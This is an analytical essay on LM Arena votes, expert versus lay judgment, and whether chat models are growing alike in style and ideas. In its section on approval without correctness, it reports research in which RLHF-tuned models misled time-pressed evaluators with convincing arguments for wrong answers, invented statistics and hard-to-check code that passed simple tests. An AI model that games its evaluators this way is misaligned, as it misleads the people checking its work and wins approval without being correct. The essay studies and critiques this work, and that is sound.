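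Arena applied style control to these scores, so differences in length and formatting probably don't explain much of the change. Arena attributes it to experts' higher standards. But the prompts differ as well as the voters, and hard prompts should favour more capable models whoever votes. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost a median of 9. That fits the difficulty explanation, although Opus 4.5 gained more without its thinking mode than with it.

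GPT-4o may do poorly with experts because they dislike its chatty manner, or just because it is an older model that struggles with hard questions. Arena could test this by asking experts to judge answers to ordinary prompts and ordinary users to judge answers to expert prompts. If it can identify its expert users, it could start by checking how they vote when they ask easy questions.

### Surge AI's 500 votes

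Surge AI puts the error rate among Arena's voters far higher than the founders do. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, while the losing answer explained that they differ in volume. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan 117, so a cook who trusted the winning answer could put nearly twice as much batter in the round pan as it was meant to hold.

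Surge sells expert annotation, so it gains if AI developers lose faith in free public votes. Surge also doesn't say who the reviewers were, how they chose the 500 votes, whether they knew the result before judging, or how they counted ties.

Surge's 52% is hard to take at face value because a reviewer who tossed a coin would disagree with half of all votes that picked a winner. The figure implies that the votes contained no information about quality as Surge's reviewers saw it. In the founders' check, the experts disagreed with voters 17% to 27% of the time. Surge may have chosen contested battles or counted every tie as a disagreement, but we can't tell without a description of its method.

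The cake pan example shows that a plainly wrong answer can win, but not how often. Surge says the voter picked it because it looked more confident, but that is a guess, since Arena's voters don't give reasons. Comparing the two pans took only a minute of arithmetic or some experience of baking, not professional training.

### How confidence hides mistakes

Some experimental evidence supports Surge's guess that a confident tone makes people miss errors. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked paid crowdworkers to judge summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, while a separate group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

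The three researchers then told the models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or in a cautious, uncertain way, without showing the crowdworkers these instructions. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the answer was assertive. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers had found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

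The "experts" here were the researchers, who knew what they were testing. Their judgments are useful as a careful second look, but they can't show how a chemist or an accountant would have voted. The crowdworkers also had trouble separating factual accuracy from their general impression of an answer. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different question, they rated it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge accuracy regardless of the request.

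A tone that hides errors is worse for a ranking than simple carelessness, because it helps some models more than others. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, so a reward model trained on such scores could easily learn to reward confidence. Hosking and colleagues found a hint that this happens. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which had not been tuned that way. But the two models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command.

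In a 2023 study of programming questions by Kabir and others, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. A reader on thezvi suspected the same of the long answers in the Llama 4 battles.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether tuning a model for approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. Participants saw answers from a model before and after tuning and judged whether each was correct.

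For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

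The researchers tuned one version of the reading model with a reward model trained on Arena votes, and another with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed their two simplest tests, after a pilot had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
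|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning, so correctness is the same on both sides of the comparison. The evaluators didn't put in less effort after tuning either. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs.

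The tuned reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used better-looking evidence, some of it invented. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of its made-up statistics. The tuned programming model produced tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed.

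Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this comes from flaws in the training. In the reading task, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received no passage. The chat model therefore had little chance of becoming more accurate and could raise its reward only by sounding more convincing.

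Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Arena-based reward on Llama 3.1, a newer model. They gave both models the full passage and let the chat model reason before answering, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen's team told them that it had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions this.

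This rerun is a partial repeat at best, since it covers one of the three set-ups and uses a model from 2024. It also didn't include human evaluators, so it can't show whether people would have accepted more of the new model's remaining mistakes. For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the problems, but they didn't retrain that model.

The criticism mostly affects the experiment's conclusions about training. Capable, motivated people accepted many more of the tuned models' wrong answers, whatever made the models write that way. This is good evidence that a well-argued mistake can persuade people who are short of time. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary tuning produces such mistakes, because a developer whose reward model is given the relevant text may get a more accurate model instead.

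Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't compare evaluators with different levels of skill. People with no time limit set the correct answers for the reading task, so the experiment tests hurried judgment. The evaluators who made mistakes were probably better qualified for their task than most Arena voters.

### The case for lay judgment

Arena's founders don't accept that experts should have the final say. According to ZDNet Korea, Anastasios Angelopoulos believes the world is turning against the idea of experts as the final judges of everything, and that people without a doctorate can hold worthwhile opinions. His co-founder Ion Stoica gave a more practical reason. Almost all the experts the team asked to evaluate models said they had no time. The team also considered AI judges, but found that they favoured long answers and were unreliable on mathematics and reasoning.

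Angelopoulos has a strong case about what people want. A parent is a better judge than a paediatrician of whether advice about a fever was clear, even though the paediatrician can tell whether it is safe. Arena voters also wrote the prompts themselves and know what they were for, while the Berkeley students had to guess. Some of the votes the students disagreed with may have been right for the people who cast them.

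Experts also disagree with each other. The two in the founders' check disagreed on about one in five of the GPT-3.5 battles, mostly those with no right answer. A developer who replaced public votes with a small panel of specialists would still be pooling preferences, and the result would depend more on who was on the panel.

The argument for relying on ordinary votes is weaker for questions of fact. Someone can judge tone well and still be wrong about a fact. Collecting more votes reduces random error, but if a confident tone misleads most people in the same direction, a million votes will give the same wrong result as a thousand, with a smaller margin of error.

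### Expertise or time?

The evidence that expert judgments differ from ordinary votes is about accuracy. In studies of general chat questions, summaries and how-to guides, questions about long passages, and short programs, people who checked carefully found errors that others had missed. But the careful judges usually also had more time or clearer instructions, and sometimes more skill, and none of the studies separates these effects.

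No comparable evidence shows that specialists prefer a different style. The closest case is the testers OpenAI overruled before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but they were experts in how models behave, not in medicine or law. Ordinary users also seem to disagree widely about formatting and emoji, so any gap between the average specialist and the average voter might be small by comparison.

Whether voters lack time or expertise affects what Arena or a developer should do. If the main problem is time, they could collect fewer votes, pay for them and ask voters to check the answers. Hosking and colleagues similarly suggest using a selected pool of trained annotators with an incentive to be accurate. That might be enough for a question about cake pans, but it might not be for one about a drug interaction or a contract clause, where a layperson with ten minutes and a search engine may not know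 what to look for.

An experiment could settle this by giving specialists and laypeople the same pairs of answers, with either one minute or ten to judge them. Some pairs would have identical facts in different styles, and others would have a planted mistake in one answer. If laypeople with ten minutes caught nearly as many mistakes as the specialists, slower voting would be a simple remedy. If they didn't, Arena would need to find specialists with time to judge those prompts.

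## Whether models are growing alike in style

Switching to another company's chat model helps an outvoted user only if that model writes differently, and companies that tune their models to please the same voters may end up with very similar models. Researchers use "homogenization" for three different ways that answers become more alike. One model may give nearly the same answer every time. Different companies' models may offer the same ideas, such as comparing time to a river. Models may also write with similar length, layout and tone, whatever they are saying.

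Most studies measure repetition and shared ideas, but the complaint about pooled votes is mainly about style. Most also measure models at a single date, so they can show that models are alike but not that they are becoming more alike.

### Arena's answers in 2024 and 2025

The best record of change in style is the Arena data that Caoui used to estimate tastes. Between the summer of 2024 and April to July 2025, the average answer roughly doubled in length, went from 6.2 bold passages to 18.0, and went from 5 bullet points to 14.5. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% to 18%, and assertive answers also became more common.

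Changes in what users asked for explain some of the rise in bold text by 2025. Requests for practical guidance, for example, grew from 10% to 19% of English battles, while mathematics shrank from 11% to 4%. But the new mix of topics can't explain most of the rise. Even if every bold passage in 2024 had appeared in an answer about practical guidance, the topic whose share grew fastest, the new mix would have raised the average only to 11.7. The data don't rule out that requests within each topic changed too.

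Caoui's data contain 55 models from 2024 and 52 from 2025, and only four appear in both periods. Some of the new models were reasoning (or "thinking") models, which may format their answers differently for reasons unrelated to voters.

A higher average also doesn't make models more alike. Suppose one company's answers contain 4 bold passages and another's contain 8, and a year later they contain 10 and 26. The average has risen from 6 to 18, much as it did on Arena, but the gap between the companies has grown from 4 to 16.

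### House styles that lasted

Caoui also compared individual models after accounting for topic and time of the battle, and found large differences between companies. Models from xAI and Google wrote the longest answers, followed by OpenAI's, while Anthropic's were consistently shorter. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini used tables in roughly 30% to 40% of their answers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used them in 24%. Anthropic's models rarely used tables.

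Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta were more upbeat than their predecessors and made more remarks like "That's a great question!" Anthropic's changed little in this respect. OpenAI's newer models also became easier to read, while Anthropic's became harder, according to an index that estimates how many years of schooling a text requires.

These figures end in July 2025, but indirect evidence suggests that models still differed in style a year later. Adjusting for style still reshuffled the ranking in the French arena's July 2026 data, which would hardly have happened if all the models wrote in much the same way.

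Anthropic's models faced the same Arena voters as other companies' models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost points for its plain style until Arena introduced style control. A shared incentive evidently doesn't force every company into the same style, though it may still push them all toward one. Anthropic may have resisted that pressure or had other priorities.

### Do models say the same things?

The best-known study of shared ideas is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chats with GPT-4 and chose 100, such as requests for a motto or a product description. More than 70 models each answered every request 50 times, with settings that allow plenty of random variation.

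The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They scored each pair of answers by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1. When one model answered a prompt 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

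Jiang and colleagues also gathered 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on answers of similar quality that divided the raters. One would expect this of a model that fits a single pooled taste. But some of the mismatch would occur even with a perfect reward model, because an average of 25 conflicting ratings is noisier than an average of 25 similar ones.

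*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much the similarity scores show. Jiang and colleagues gave one point of reference, a score of only 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will score higher, because they share a topic and a vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues themselves call this range a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

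Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs from one model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The pairs in the original study were therefore more alike than the pairs with different ideas, but a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

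They also reexamined the original study's main example, in which 25 models' metaphors for time seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Jiang's team shared answers from 43 models with them, and 90% of those answers used the river, while only 3% used weaving. The rest were spread across many rarer comparisons. The answers were therefore still concentrated, but around one metaphor rather than two. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

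People might also usually choose the river, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting human answers to three prompts, but they didn't use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used a better source of human answers. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and kept only prompts that several people had answered. Two people's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.75 for answers from two different models and 0.86 for two answers from the same model. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in every language except Basque.

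The human baseline makes this the strongest evidence that models share content to an unusual degree, but the comparison is imperfect because the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Cutting all answers to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers, but the researchers didn't report the same check for pairs of different models. All 23 models were also open-weight, so the results may not hold for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

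### One word at a time

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) counted exact matches instead of using similarity scores. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, eight times each. When the prompt was to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". When it was simply to pick a word, 46% were "serendipity". In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

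The census is a rare record of change over time because it includes both older and newer models. Parikh measured, in bits, how surprising each model's answers were given the other models' answers. A score one bit lower means that a model's answers are, on average, about twice as common among the others. Google's models fell from 2.11 bits for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and OpenAI's fell from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Grok and Qwen models also became more conventional.

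Anthropic's models did too at first, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score in the census at 1.00, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was back at 1.98. Parikh found no overall trend after accounting for each model's size class. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to old models. If most of the pool is recent, a model from 2023 can look unusual just because the common answers have changed since then.

None of this measures style, since a single word has no layout and hardly any tone. The embedding studies don't measure it well either. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different prompts had an average similarity of 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did, so a model's style hardly affected the score unless the answers also shared a topic. Claude shows that a model family can be distinctive in style but predictable in content. Earlier Claude models stood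 out on Arena for their short answers and steady tone, yet a later one gave the most predictable one-word answers of any model in the census.

### Where variety gets lost

Tuning to the same votes could, in theory, make different models alike. Suppose one model writes the long answer 30% of the time and another writes it 70% of the time, and both are tuned with β = 0.1 to votes that prefer the long answer 58% of the time. By the earlier formula for two answers, the shares become 91.5% and 98.3%, so the gap between the models shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 7. Preference collapse can also eliminate rare answers from each model separately.

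For content, however, much of the variety seems to disappear before preference tuning begins. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, followed four open models from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families through training. Such models first go through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches them to imitate example answers, then preference tuning, and then reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify as correct. On the prompts from the Hivemind study, each model's answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, with similarity scores above 0.7 for most prompts. The later stages raised the average score only modestly.

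Fortier and colleagues then asked whether the example answers had caused this. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which used the topics they planned to test. The tuned model still favoured particular comparisons for most of those topics, which suggests it had learned them from its original training text. After the researchers added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still wrote about rivers. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor to change this.

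This supports the view that models share ideas because they learned from similar text, but it is much weaker evidence about style. A sandwich metaphor may appear once in a training set, while bold text or a cheerful opening can appear in thousands of examples. In one version of the same experiment, the 30 examples began "Like [a thing], [the topic] is", and the preferred comparisons stayed broadly the same in this new sentence pattern. This suggests that models learn form easily, and developers may be able to change how a model writes with far fewer examples than they need to change the ideas it produces.

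Other evidence on timing is mixed. In Parikh's tests of three open training pipelines, supervised fine-tuning was also the step that moved models' answers furthest towards those of other models. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports a 2026 finding by Karouzos and colleagues that some model families lost most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning and others in direct preference optimization.

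Pooled votes could also contribute to a loss of variety that appears early in training. The example answers used in fine-tuning may come from older chat models that developers had already tuned on preferences, and a new model would pick up those preferences by imitating the answers. Jiang and colleagues list text generated by other models as one possible reason that different companies' models agree, though they couldn't check this because companies don't publish their training data.

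Fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce variety, either. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often a model's answers to the same survey question matched. Before fine-tuning, three of four small models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After enough fine-tuning on real people's responses, all four came close to the human rate. Training on varied human answers can apparently give a model human variety, at least for survey questions with a known spread of responses.

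### A taste for the familiar

Voters may also add to the effect of shared training text. Skobelev and colleagues describe a 2025 study by a different team, also cited as Zhang and colleagues, in which raters tended to favour answers to which a base model gave a higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct.

Even a slight preference for familiar answers can matter after tuning. Suppose a model gives a familiar answer 60% of the time and an equally good but unusual one 40% of the time, and 51% of voters prefer the familiar one. At β = 0.1, the tuned model gives the familiar answer 69% of the time. If companies train on much the same text, their models will mostly agree on which answers are familiar, and tuning will push them all towards those answers.

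The census fits this account. Its most unusual answers came mainly from models with little post-training, or with training that gave them a particular persona, while the mainstream companies' assistants were the most conventional. When Parikh made the unusual models always give their most probable answer, most of them moved back towards the common choices. Those models therefore tended to have the same most probable answers as the others but gave them less often. Heavier tuning may mostly make models give those answers more consistently, though the census can't show whether preference data or some other part of training is responsible.

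### Keeping variety during preference tuning

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, tested whether a model can learn from preferences without losing so much variety. Their method changes which answers the developer compares:

1. The model writes many answers to one prompt.
2. A reward model or a simple rule scores them.
3. From the high-scoring answers, the method picks the most unusual as the winner.
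4. From the low-scoring answers, it picks the most common as the loser.
5. The developer applies direct preference optimization to these pairs as usual.

Ordinary preference tuning picks the highest-scoring answer as the winner, whereas this method accepts any answer that is good enough and favors rare answers over common ones of similar quality.

In one test, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original model named more than a tenth of them Astrid. Compared with ordinary preference tuning, the new method increased the variety of these details by up to 45.6%. In another test, where the model listed five keywords for a story with a given title, variety rose by 74.6% while win rates stayed similar to those of standard methods.

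The first test also shows that a model's answers can become less varied even when no one prefers the ones that remain. The rule rewarded any reply in the right format, regardless of the name, but ordinary preference tuning still made the model's choices less varied. Some of what looks like the effect of voters' taste may therefore come from the training procedure.

Lanchantin and colleagues used small tasks in which variety is easy to count, and they didn't test length, layout or tone. Their method could be adapted to style by counting an answer as unusual when its layout is rare. That would make one model's answers more varied, but it wouldn't make different companies' models less alike or ensure that plain answers go to the people who want them.

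Users can recover some variety through prompting, without retraining the model. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would say, the share of classifiable metaphors that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But many more metaphors became hard to classify, and the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. The researchers also didn't check whether the new metaphors were good.

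### Telling models apart

Sun and colleagues provided evidence against convergence in 2025 by showing that a program can learn to identify which model wrote a text. This would be impossible if models wrote identically, but a program can succeed by combining differences too small for a reader to notice. Suppose one model uses a certain wording rather than an alternative 30% of the time, and another does so 40% of the time. Given one such choice, a program would identify the model correctly 55% of the time. Given 200 independent choices of this kind, it would be right about 93% of the time.

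*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a language model to score 18 others, reports that models are becoming more similar in their reasoning but differ in how they deal with users, including how sycophantic they are. If that holds up, switching models could make a noticeable difference to someone who dislikes flattery.

*Same Voice, Different Lab* finds more similarity. It ranked personality traits for each of several leading models and compared the rankings. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.76 and was highest, at 0.91, between Claude 4.5 and GPT-5. The rankings differed most on traits in the middle, many of which concern style.

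Nearly any company would want its assistant to be more helpful than hostile, and agreement on such traits could produce a strong correlation between the trait rankings of two models with quite different manners. As with the embedding scores, a baseline would help, such as how closely the rankings of two human customer-service workers would agree.

### How much can be put down to votes

The average answer on Arena became longer, more heavily formatted and more cheerful between 2024 and 2025. The evidence doesn't show that companies' styles grew more alike, and at least some of them moved apart in tone and reading difficulty.

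Pooled votes are a plausible cause of the shared drift, since voters reward length, bold text and a positive tone, and tuning can magnify small preferences. But other causes could also explain Caoui's figures, such as the arrival of reasoning models or companies copying each other's successful products. Fortier and colleagues noticed more bold text in their sample answers at the end of training than after supervised fine-tuning. Between those two points, the models went through both preference tuning and training on verifiable answers. They also didn't count the bold text, so this is only a hint that later stages matter more for style than for ideas.

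Researchers could use Arena's published battles to test directly whether styles are converging. For each period, they could take pairs of answers from different companies to the same prompt and measure the gap in length, bold text, emoji and tone. The length gap would have to be relative, because if every answer doubled in length, the difference in words would double too. If the gaps shrank among comparable models on similar prompts, the companies' models would be growing alike in style.

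Finding the cause would take a training experiment. Researchers could take open models from several developers, choosing ones that differ in style, and tune two copies of each, one on ordinary pooled votes and the other on comparisons chosen so that no style wins more often than another. If only the copies tuned on pooled votes grew closer in style, the votes would be the cause. If both sets converged equally, the more likely cause would be the training procedure or the text all the models had learned from.
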